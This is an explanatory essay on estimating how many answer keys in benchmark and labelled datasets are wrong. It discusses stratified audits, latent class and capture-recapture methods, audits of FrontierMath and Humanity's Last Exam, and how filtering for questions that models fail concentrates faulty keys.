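An error count can miss a lot if nobody checks the items that raised no suspicion. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets, including the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ImageNet, a program compared the labels with a model's predictions and flagged 5,440 images. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged image, and fewer than three supported the given label on 2,916 of them. This gave an error rate of about 6%, which Northcutt and colleagues presented as a lower bound.

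Experts then reviewed one randomly chosen unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with the crowdworkers' five, and found fault with 16% of the labels. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so the missed faults amounted to about 14% of all labels. Including them raised the estimated share of faulty labels from 6% to "closer to 20%", which means the original search had found only about three in ten of the faults.

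More than half of the faults in the unflagged images occurred because the picture showed two of the labelled objects, so its label was incomplete rather than wrong. If we exclude these cases and combine the experts' findings for flagged and unflagged images, about 9% of the labels were wrong.

The same calculation works for any set that can be divided into groups, or strata, with different error rates. The builder samples each stratum separately and weights its error rate by its share of the set:

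*e* = (share of stratum 1 × its error rate) + (share of stratum 2 × its error rate) + …

The builder of an answer key can use the voting record to group questions into strata. For instance, if an answer needs three matching votes from up to five experts, the builder could sample separately from the questions that the first three experts settled and those that needed a fifth, and take more from the second group because it probably contains more errors.

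Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) divided *SynthAVE*, a set of 12,726 synthetic product descriptions, into strata. Each label records whether the description supports a stated attribute of the product, contradicts it or leaves it open. The program that generated each description also labeled it, and 21 AI judges (seven models, each with three prompts) voted on the label. The majority agreed with the original label on 88.9% of the items, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted these labels without human review. An expert decided the labels for the remaining 1,416 items.

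To estimate the error among the accepted items, an expert checked 400 of them and overturned 12, or 3.0%. All 12 came from the 300 sampled items on which the judges had been split, and none from the 100 on which they were unanimous. Split votes made up three-quarters of the sample but only 59.2% of the accepted items, so the raw 3.0% is too high. The weighted error rate is

40.8% × 0% + 59.2% × 4.0% = 2.37%

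These items are 88.9% of the set, which gives an overall error rate of 2.1% if the expert made no mistakes on the disputed items. Scarinci and colleagues say they couldn't test this assumption because only one expert decided those items. They also say that an audit of 400 items leaves considerable sampling error, and their interval for label accuracy runs from 96.7% to 99.0%.

That interval is too narrow because it treats the error rate among unanimous items as zero. Finding no errors in 100 items is consistent with a rate of up to 3%, which could add about one percentage point to the overall error. The unanimous votes are also weaker evidence than they look because the judges' mistakes overlapped. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

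The detection rate is uncertain here too, since the expert saw the majority's label while checking it. A second person later relabelled the same 400 items blind and agreed with the expert on 395, which is reassuring. But the paper also reports that the second person overturned only five of the majority's labels. This is hard to reconcile with their agreement on 395 items, which would require the second person to have overturned at least seven of the 12 labels the expert overturned.

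Santhoshkumar V (2026) made a similar estimate in *TamilEOT*, a set of 18,485 pauses in Tamil telephone calls. An audio language model labelled each pause according to whether the speaker had finished. A human listener judged 197 clips without seeing any label, and the accuracy of the model's labels depended on whether the two sources of evidence recorded for each clip agreed.

| | Share of the test clips | Label accuracy |
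|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 62.3% | 99.3% |
| Sources conflict | 37.7% | 93.5% |
| Weighted average | | 97.1% |

Santhoshkumar V cautions that the 97.1% is extrapolated from 197 clips scored by one listener. The model differed from the listener on only about five of them, and even without weighting, five in 197 is compatible with an error rate from 1% to 6%. The same clips were also used to choose this model from seven candidates, and the winner of such a comparison tends to look slightly better than it is.

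The listener also made mistakes. On three clips, the output of all seven candidate models differed from the human verdict. Santhoshkumar V listened again, decided the models were right, and corrected the record. Checking mismatches is sound practice, but these corrections could only raise the measured accuracy of the labels. If the listener and the chosen model had made the same mistake on a clip, the label would have counted as correct.

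## Estimating the remaining error from the raters' own answers

A re-check needs new experts, who may be hard to find. Several statistical methods can instead estimate accuracy from the validators' existing votes, without knowing any of the right answers. Each method has to assume something about how the experts' mistakes are related. If the experts share mistakes and the method assumes they don't, it will usually underestimate the residual key error *e*.

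### Solving for accuracy

In the running example, the pool of 1,000 four-option questions with 100 traps, two experts agree on 71.05% of questions. Suppose the builder makes the same assumptions as the independence formula: equally accurate experts whose mistakes are independent and evenly spread. If *A* is the share of questions on which they agree, then

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/3

Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

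4*p*² − 2*p* + 1 − 3*A* = 0

Its larger root is the estimate of each expert's accuracy:

*p* = (1 + √(12*A* − 3)) / 4

With *A* = 0.7105, *p* is 0.838. The experts would then agree on a wrong answer on (1 − 0.838)²/3 = 0.88% of questions, which makes *e* 0.88/71.05, or 1.2%. Their actual average accuracy is 78.5%, and the actual *e* is 7.9%. The estimate of *e* is too low because the traps produce many matching wrong answers, and the formula treats nearly every match as a sign of knowledge.

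A weaker assumption gives a safer but less informative result. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume only that when one annotator is right, the others are at least as likely to be right as usual. Two equally accurate experts are then both right, and therefore agree, on at least *p*² of questions, so *p* can't exceed √*A*, here 84.3%. At least 15.7% of each expert's answers must be wrong, but this limit doesn't determine how many more are wrong or how often the two experts' mistakes coincide.

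Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about a culture without knowing the "right answers." Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, tested a solution on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. They counted the matching answers for each pair of students and used the matches to estimate what share of the answers each student knew rather than guessed. The average estimate was 54%, compared with 49% when they used the real key, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.93.

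Romney and colleagues then inferred the key itself, giving more weight to the students who seemed to know more. They got 39 of the 40 answers right. The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was Burton, which most students marked as true (the star was Kirk Douglas). The calculated probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they implied almost no error, yet 2.5% of the inferred key was wrong.

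### Telling the raters apart

With three raters, we no longer have to assume that all are equally accurate. Suppose that the questions are true-or-false, that each rater is equally accurate on true and false statements, and that their mistakes are independent. For raters 1 and 2,

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three isolates one rater:

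(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

Three of the students tested by Romney and colleagues show how well this works on a small sample. The first agreed with the second on 67.5% of questions and with the third on 62.5%, while the second and third agreed on 85%. The right-hand side is 0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.125, so the first student's estimated accuracy is 67.7%, compared with 67.5% when scored against the real key. The method correctly identified this student as the weakest, but it estimated the other two at 99.5% and 85.4% when both were actually right 90% of the time.

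### Latent class models

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a more general method, which also allows each rater a particular pattern of mistakes, such as often choosing B when the answer is C. Statisticians call this a latent class model, because the true answer is a category (a class) that nobody observes. The calculation goes as follows:

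1. Give each question a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Work out how often each rater gives each response when the provisional answer is A, B, C or D.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The average probability that a kept question's key is wrong is then an estimate of *e*.

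Whether the votes contain enough information depends on the number of raters. Suppose *R* raters judge whether each question is sound or faulty. Each rater has two unknown error rates, one for sound questions and one for faulty ones, and the share of faulty questions is also unknown, so there are 2*R* + 1 unknowns. The votes can form 2ᴿ patterns, but the shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so only 2ᴿ − 1 shares are free to vary. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the resulting counts.

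| Raters | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

With two raters, many different sets of error rates fit the votes equally well. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem in a comparison of two laboratory tests on 93 wound specimens. The estimates changed with the program's starting values, so the researchers didn't interpret them.

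Three raters give exactly as many observable quantities as unknowns. The model can then estimate the unknowns, but no information is left to test whether the raters' mistakes were independent. Four raters make a test possible, but Walter and Irwig warn that it may miss shared mistakes and that a poor fit can have other causes.

Asking the same rater to judge each question several times is a poor substitute for adding raters. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven AI models repeatedly judged 250 items. In every setting, repeated judgements of the same item were correlated strongly enough to invalidate a statistical model that treats them as independent.

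Even with enough raters, the equations have a second solution in which "sound" and "faulty" are swapped and every rater is usually wrong. Analysts exclude it by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong, as *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) does for human coders. That assumption is reasonable for a pool of questions as a whole but false for the trap questions in it.

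Walter and Irwig applied the model to three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimated that the second radiologist missed 36% of real cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the others, and raised more false alarms. This radiologist may have been less accurate or may have used different criteria. But the first and third may instead have made some of the same mistakes, which would make the second look worse. The model has seven unknowns and the votes provide only seven observable quantities, so the votes can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

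### The same votes with a different error rate

Three raters answering four-option questions provide 63 observable quantities for 39 unknowns, which nominally leaves 24 for testing the model. But the letters of the options are arbitrary. If the builder shuffles them and the raters are equally accurate, the only useful information is how often all three agree, how often exactly two agree, and how often all three differ.

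The table below compares the running example with a pool that has no traps, where every expert is right on 83.8% of questions and mistakes are independent.

| | No traps, independent mistakes | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts agree | 588 | 588 |
| Exactly two agree | 367 | 367 |
| None agree | 45 | 45 |
| *e* if two experts must agree | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| *e* if three experts must agree | 0.1% | 5.9% |

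Rounded to whole questions, the two pools produce identical vote counts. The match is this close partly because of the numbers in the example, but it shows that a model can fit the votes almost perfectly and still miss most of the wrong keys. A fourth expert would hardly help to tell the pools apart. The clearest difference would be in the number of questions that split the experts two against two, about 43 in the running example and 37 in the other pool, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

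The builder could try to fix this by adding shared mistakes to the model, but would then have to choose what form they take. A Gaussian random effects model assumes that difficulty varies smoothly from one question to the next. A finite mixture model assumes that questions fall into a few types, such as easy and hard. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form can bias the estimated error rates and the estimated share of cases with the disease. They also found that data from only a few tests may not be enough to identify the right form. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews later simulations and reports that the two forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. In an answer key, each expert plays the role of a test, and the agreement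 rules described earlier rarely involve more than five experts.

### Comparisons with official records

In some studies, researchers could compare a latent class model's estimates with the truth. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three ways whether they had ever received a D or F. The researchers also had the university's records. The table gives the share of graduates with such a grade who denied it.

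| Wording of the question | Model's estimate | University records |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Worst grade received | 1.2% | 25.0% |

Graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade under the first wording probably did the same under the third, so their two answers matched and the model treated them as true. The model still correctly identified the second wording as the least accurate. That wording may have done worse because many people don't think of a D as a failing grade.

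The same thing happened with three hearing tests given to 666 people. The model estimated that the first test wrongly reported a hearing problem in 12.9% of people without one, but the true figure was 40.1%. For all three tests, the estimates of both kinds of error were 14 to 27 percentage points too low. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived the formulas for the three-test case and concluded that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

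Spencer explains why the model tends to understate the raters' error rates. Its hidden category is whatever best accounts for the agreement among raters, so under fairly general conditions it makes them look as accurate as possible. But Spencer also constructs a case in which the model overstates the error rates because the ratings depend on some other feature of the items, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed minimum.

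### Counting the faults that nobody found

Capture-recapture is a simpler method for reviewers who search a finished set for faulty questions. Biologists developed it to estimate animal populations, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its first use for software faults to 1992. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faulty questions and another, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If they also found half of all the faults, there must be 30:

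20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two reviewers found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. Because the numbers are small, the total could be from 25 to about 36 even if every assumption holds.

This is a latent class model with two raters. Walter and Irwig show that it doesn't need a third rater if we also assume that reviewers never call a sound question faulty, because this removes two of the five unknowns and the three observable quantities are enough to estimate the rest. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported fault before it is counted. If five of the questions that only the first reviewer reported turned out to be sound, the estimated total would fall from 30 to 22.5.

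The method also assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 50 questions are faulty. Eight have obvious faults, such as a missing figure, which both reviewers notice. Of the other 42, the first reviewer finds 12 and the second finds seven, with two in common, as we would expect if they worked independently. The lists again contain 20 and 15 faults with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30, but 25 faults remain instead of five. The obvious faults increased the overlap, which made both reviewers seem more thorough than they were.

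Faults that neither reviewer could recognise, such as a trap answer that both believe, appear on neither list, so the estimate doesn't include them. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer checks mainly the calculations and the other mainly the wording, because their lists will overlap very little. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested the method on real faults in software requirements documents. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

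### What the votes can't supply

The methods in this section are more reliable for ranking questions by how likely their answers are to be wrong than for counting the errors. When Romney and colleagues used only four students to infer their 40-question key, they got 37 answers right. The model gave a probability of at least 99% to 28 of the answers, and all 28 were correct. All three mistakes were on questions that split the students two against two. Someone building a key could review such splits first, but a question that every expert gets wrong in the same way will rank last.

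A builder can also use the models to decide which validators need more training, provided that no group of validators shares mistakes. The estimate of *e* is best treated as a probable minimum. In the running example, an estimate of 1.2% would be a reason to expect at least eight or nine wrong keys among the 711 kept questions, but it would not justify expecting fewer than 50.

To estimate *e*, the builder needs information beyond the votes. One option is a second pool with a different share of faulty questions. If each rater's error rates are the same in both pools, two raters provide six observable quantities for six unknowns. Spencer describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair used this method to compare the verdicts of judges and juries in 411 burglary and car theft trials. They estimated that judges never convicted defendants who should have been acquitted, but the standard error was 40 percentage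 points, so the data hardly constrained the estimate.

Another option is to add prior beliefs about each rater's accuracy. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* did this for four methods of finding pneumonia cases. When the votes are uninformative, the result mostly reflects those beliefs.

A builder could instead measure the experts' accuracy on questions with proven answers. In the running example, accuracy of 78.5% means that two experts give 430 wrong answers between them on 1,000 questions. They disagree on 289.5 questions, and each disagreement involves at least one wrong answer. That leaves at most 140.5 wrong answers on the questions where they agree, which is about 70 joint errors, so *e* can't exceed 9.9%. This limit doesn't assume that the experts err independently, but it does require the proven questions to have the same share of traps as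 the pool. If the proven questions had no traps, the experts would score 85% on them, and the same calculation would give a limit of 0.7%, far below the true 7.9%.

The most useful addition is a set of reliable answers to a random part of the pool. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises follow-up work by Albert and Dodd, who found that knowing the answers to even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. If the builder in the running example obtained full derivations for 100 of the kept questions, about eight would turn out to have a wrong key, whereas the model that assumes independence predicts about one.

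## What later audits found in expert-checked question sets

Researchers have re-examined several sets of hard questions that experts had already checked, and in some sets they found faults in at least 40% of the questions. Estimating the residual key error *e* from such a figure requires knowing what the auditors counted as a fault and how they chose the questions to examine.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). When reviewers checked a random subsample again, they found errors that needed correcting in about one problem in 20.

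The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a guesser would get right less than 1% of the time, so blind reviewers would rarely have matched a wrong key by chance. But few reviewers can spend days on each problem, so many probably came closer to approving an existing solution than to deriving their own.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and people then reviewed them. It published the result that June in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

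| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Most of the faulty problems could be repaired, but in Tier 4 Epoch AI removed seven of the 19.

The jump from 5% to 42% exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the two figures may not count the same things. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts the original estimate at 7%, counting a problem as erroneous if it has a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the answer key or the answer-checking program. The closest later equivalent is the one-third of problems flagged for fatal errors, although that count came before the human review. On this comparison, the first estimate was too low by a factor of about five instead of eight. The 42% may also include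 lesser faults, and the changelog doesn't separate wrong keys from other errors, so none of these numbers gives *e*.

Chance can't explain a fivefold gap. If a third of the problems were faulty and the second reviewers caught every fault, they would find one faulty problem or none only 0.3% of the time, even in a sample of 20. They must have missed most of the faults that the later review counted. Dividing 5% or 7% by a third gives a detection rate between 0.15 and 0.21, about the same as for the single annotators who looked for errors in chatbots' medical answers.

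A list of known errors was an even worse guide. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. By then at least one AI model had solved 165 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%), and Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts might raise the share to 70%. Subtracting the assumed 10% of errors left about 20% of problems that the models seemed unable to solve. The review later changed 43% of the problems in those tiers, which equals the share that no model had solved. These totals don't show how far the two groups overlap, and a model can sometimes answer a badly worded problem as its writer intended. Still, the unsolved problems could no longer count as evidence of difficulty until someone had checked their answer keys.

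### Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to examine all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many subjects. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. AI models attempted each question eight times to help find suspicious cases, and internal experts made the final decision. If a question looked repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections, and an internal expert chose between them or combined them.

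| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Not all of the 73% of HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues revised or marked uncertain are wrong. They verified a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so many of the 689 uncertain questions may be fine. In some of the 1,143 revised questions, only the worked solution changed, which doesn't affect marking.

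Their published scores allow a better estimate. They tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and separately on those whose question or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, gained 38.04 percentage points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.04 = 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

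About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the wording or the answer that Zhai and colleagues could identify and repair. Some of these questions were badly written but had a correct key, and an unknown number of the uncertain questions still have wrong keys.

Many of the faults were plain mistakes in the answer. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the eye muscles. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, but the cells that control this nerve are in the midbrain. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be invalid. Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of HLE's chemistry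 and biology answers were likely wrong.

In physics, fewer than 30% of the answers that failed the first stage turned out to be valid, but most of the others were uncertain. The reviewers often couldn't establish whether the question was well posed.

### From 202 questions to 116

The physicists who worked with Ansari and colleagues reached firmer conclusions. They reduced HLE's 202 text-only physics questions to 116. The 86 removed questions are 43% of the total, but this isn't an error rate for the whole set, because the reviewers examined fewer than half of the questions.

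GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, had up to five attempts at each question and stopped as soon as the grader accepted an answer. It failed 98 questions. Reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its key, four to the grader and eight to the model. The final 116 questions consist of the 12 that reviewers judged sound and 104 unreviewed questions on which the grader had accepted an answer.

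Reviewers audited two other sets in the same project more fully. They examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of how the model had answered. They did not examine the other 14 because their time and expertise were limited.

| Set | Questions | Questions reviewed | Faulty | Share of the set that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
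| HLE physics | 202 | 98 that the model failed | 86 | at least 43% |
| PRISM-Physics sample | 100 | 74 that the model failed | 26 | at least 26% |
| UGPhysics sample | 100 | 22 that the model failed | 18 | at least 18% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 that the model failed | 13 | at least 13% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | all 50 | 30 | 60% |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 that matched reviewers' expertise | 21 | 38% of those reviewed |

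The minimums assume that the reviewers were right. In HLE physics, two reviewers classified 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24. Each time, one blamed the question or key, the other blamed the model or the grader, and a third reviewer decided. Even if the third reviewer had blamed the model or the grader all 24 times, at least 62 faulty questions would remain, or 31% of the set.

These counts again combine wrong keys with ambiguity and missing assumptions, and a single question can have both kinds of fault. One question in CMT-Benchmark asks which of four statements about a quantum magnet are correct, but doesn't say how many dimensions the magnet has. The key listed only the first and third statements, but after a reviewer added the missing assumptions, the first three were correct. The reviewers repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of the 21 in CritPt.

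Only one reviewer checked each question in those two sets, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. For CritPt, there is some outside support. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the set's problem statements.

Expert curation has not always been enough to remove defects. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of software tasks, in 2024, but later audits found further defects in sets of this kind. In 2026 OpenAI explained why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the coding ability of the most advanced models.

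### Wrong keys that models reproduce

Auditing only the questions that a model fails saves a lot of work, but it can't find a wrong key that the model reproduces. Reviewers examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found that 30 were faulty. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the key at least once in four attempts on 36 questions and failed the other 14 every time. Auditing only those 14 would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions.

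Many of those 16 probably had a missing assumption that the model filled in as the writer intended, so their keys may have been correct. The same could be true of some of the 104 HLE questions that nobody reviewed. If those 104 were faulty as often as the 36 matched questions in CMT-Benchmark (at least 44%), the share of faulty questions in HLE physics would be about 65% instead of 43%. The two sets differ too much for 65% to be a real estimate, but reviewing a random sample of the 104 would provide one.

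Giving the model several attempts makes this kind of audit less sensitive. Suppose a model answers the 711 questions kept in the running example with the same tendencies as the experts.

| | One attempt | Five independent attempts, all of which must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model fails | 122 | 7 |
| Wrong keys among them | 21.6 | 5.7 |
| Share of failures with a wrong key | 18% | 81% |
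| Share of all 56 wrong keys found | 38% | 10% |

With five attempts, the model almost always finds the right answer to a sound ordinary question. It also almost always gives the trap answer at least once, so the grader marks it correct when the key wrongly lists that answer. The auditors would find that wrong keys had caused four in five failures, and they might conclude that they had cleaned the set, even though they had found only one in ten of the wrong keys.

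A real model often repeats its own mistakes, so its attempts aren't independent and the true effect would be smaller. But we can't infer how many bad keys remain elsewhere from a high share among the failures, such as the 88% of HLE's physics failures that were faulty questions.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Builders of hard tests often remove questions that current models can answer. A model usually fails a question with a wrong key, however easy it is, so this filter tends to raise the share of wrong keys:

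wrong share after the filter = wrong share before × (share of wrong-keyed questions kept / share of all questions kept)

Suppose that 3% of the keys are wrong, and that models fail every question with a wrong key and 30% of the others. The filter keeps 3% + 0.3 × 97% = 32.1% of the pool, and 3/32.1 = 9.3% of the questions it keeps have a wrong key. That share rises as models get better at answering correctly keyed questions, and falls if their answers match some of the wrong keys.

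| Sound questions that models fail | Wrong keys afterwards, if models fail all wrong-keyed questions | If they fail half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 24% | 13% |
| 5% | 38% | 24% |
| 1% | 76% | 61% |

An error rate measured before the filter therefore doesn't apply to the finished set. If the builder in the running example kept only the 122 questions that the model failed on its single attempt, *e* would rise from 7.9% to 17.7%, even though the model's answers match most of the wrong keys.

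Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's validation images, which people have relabelled twice. He kept the images whose original label image classifiers failed to predict, then used the newer labels to count how many of those original labels were wrong. The last two columns below follow from his figures and the formula.

| Filter | Images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Wrongly labelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
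|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One classifier fails | about 25% | 28% | about 63% | about 20% |
| Four models all fail | 10.8% | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| 66 classifiers all fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

At least one of the 66 classifiers reproduced the wrong label on about 79% of the wrongly labelled images, which contradicts the assumption that models fail every such item. The classifiers may have done this because they had all learned from training images with similar mistakes. The filter still raised the share of wrong labels from 11% to 61% among the remaining images, because it removed more than 98% of the correctly labelled ones.

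Few of the surviving images would suit a hard test. Only 11% had a correct label, showed a single object, and contained nothing that any of the 66 classifiers named. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. In the second relabelling, the share of wrong labels was even higher, at 69%. The two relabellings agreed on whether the label was right for 86% of images.

Guo found that each time the number of images kept was halved, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. A curve based on this pattern had an average error of 2.4 percentage points for new classifiers on the same images, but it was much less accurate on some other collections. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, it predicted that 46% of the images all 66 classifiers failed would be mislabelled, but people found that 67% were. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures on which good classifiers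 make very few mistakes, only 0.8% of all labels are wrong, but seven of the 13 images kept by one of the strictest filters were mislabelled.

The effect isn't inevitable. ImageNet-A's builders collected photographs that classifiers failed on, and people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. One annotator, who saw the labels but no model's answers, judged 10% of the labels in a sample to be wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The figure is rough because the annotator could decide only 140 of 200 images, but it suggests that careful human selection after filtering can offset much of the effect.

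The study's closest comparison to an expert question set is VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures that ten people each answered. For 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten gave the official answer. Among questions that six AI models all failed, the share was 66%. A disputed answer may still be correct, but these results show that selecting questions that models fail also collects questions with doubtful keys. In AdVQA, another set, which kept questions that fooled models but removed those that annotators judged invalid, only 10.5% of answers were disputed.

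Guo lists HLE among the benchmarks built from questions that current models had to fail. This may be one reason reviewers later found so many faults in it, although the error rate of its original pool is unknown. In the scores from Zhai and colleagues, GPT-5.2 matched the original key on 14% of the questions they later changed and, by subtraction, on about 40% of the rest. Filtering again to keep only the questions it failed would raise the share of changed questions from 26% to 34%. The increase is modest because the model also failed about 60% of the questions that needed no change. Filtering with a model that could answer 95% of those would leave a set in which most of the questions were faulty.

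### Flagging suspicious keys with item response theory

A wrong key leaves another trace when many models answer the same questions. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. When the key is wrong, the strong models may work out the right answer and so match the key less often. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, provides a way to measure this. It estimates an ability θ for each model and describes each question by the following curve:

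chance of matching the key = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The floor is roughly the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling is the chance that an extremely strong one does.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a test that fits this curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. The test flags the key if the curve with the ceiling of 0 fits the models' answers better. For a four-option question with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and a floor of 25%, the curve with a ceiling of 1 predicts that a weak model (θ = −2) matches the key 34% of the time and a strong one (θ = 2) 91% of the time. The curve with a ceiling of 0 predicts 22% for the weak model and 3% for the strong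 one.

Land and Bikel, who devised the test, applied it to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks consist of factual or mathematical questions, and others require choosing the best of several responses to a request. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did almost as well, at 91.5%. Someone building a question set with only a few good models could probably use this count instead.

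These percentages depend on another AI model, GPT-5.4, which judged which labels were wrong by combining the assessments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key, the test will flag it, and GPT-5.4 may then also judge it wrong. The results also provide little evidence about expert questions. The benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, but Land and Bikel assumed all of its keys were correct because they couldn't judge them without specialists.

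The method works least well on the hardest questions. If every model gives the same wrong answer, weak and strong models can't be compared, so Land and Bikel had to analyse these questions separately. If a trap misleads strong models more often than weak ones, the strong models will match a wrong key more often, and the question will look sound.

A model may also match wrong keys because it has learned them. One reward model, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with the detected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Including many such models in the analysis would make wrong keys harder to detect.

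Even where the test works well, it misses many faulty items. It flagged 874 of the 19,164 items in the main analysis, and 81% of those were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Only 3% of the unflagged items had these faults, but that still amounts to about 550 faulty items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. Correcting every flagged item would therefore leave more than two-fifths of the faulty items in place.

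## What the remaining error does to measured accuracy

A model's score on a question set is the share of its answers that match the key. Wrong keys lower the score of a model that answers correctly and raise the score of one that makes the same mistakes as the experts. The size of both effects depends on the residual key error, *e*, and the match rate on wrong keys, *r*, which is the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the model gives the same answer as the key.

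### The score formula

Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the rightly keyed questions. These make up 1 − *e* of the set, so they contribute *a*(1 − *e*) to the score. On the other questions, the model earns a point only when it gives the key's wrong answer, which adds *e* × *r*:

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e* × *r*

A perfect solver has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0 and therefore scores 1 − *e*, the accuracy ceiling. In the running example, where two experts agree on 711 of 1,000 questions, *e* is 7.9% and the ceiling is 92.1%. (By the same reasoning, a perfect listener would score about 97.1% against TamilEOT's labels.)

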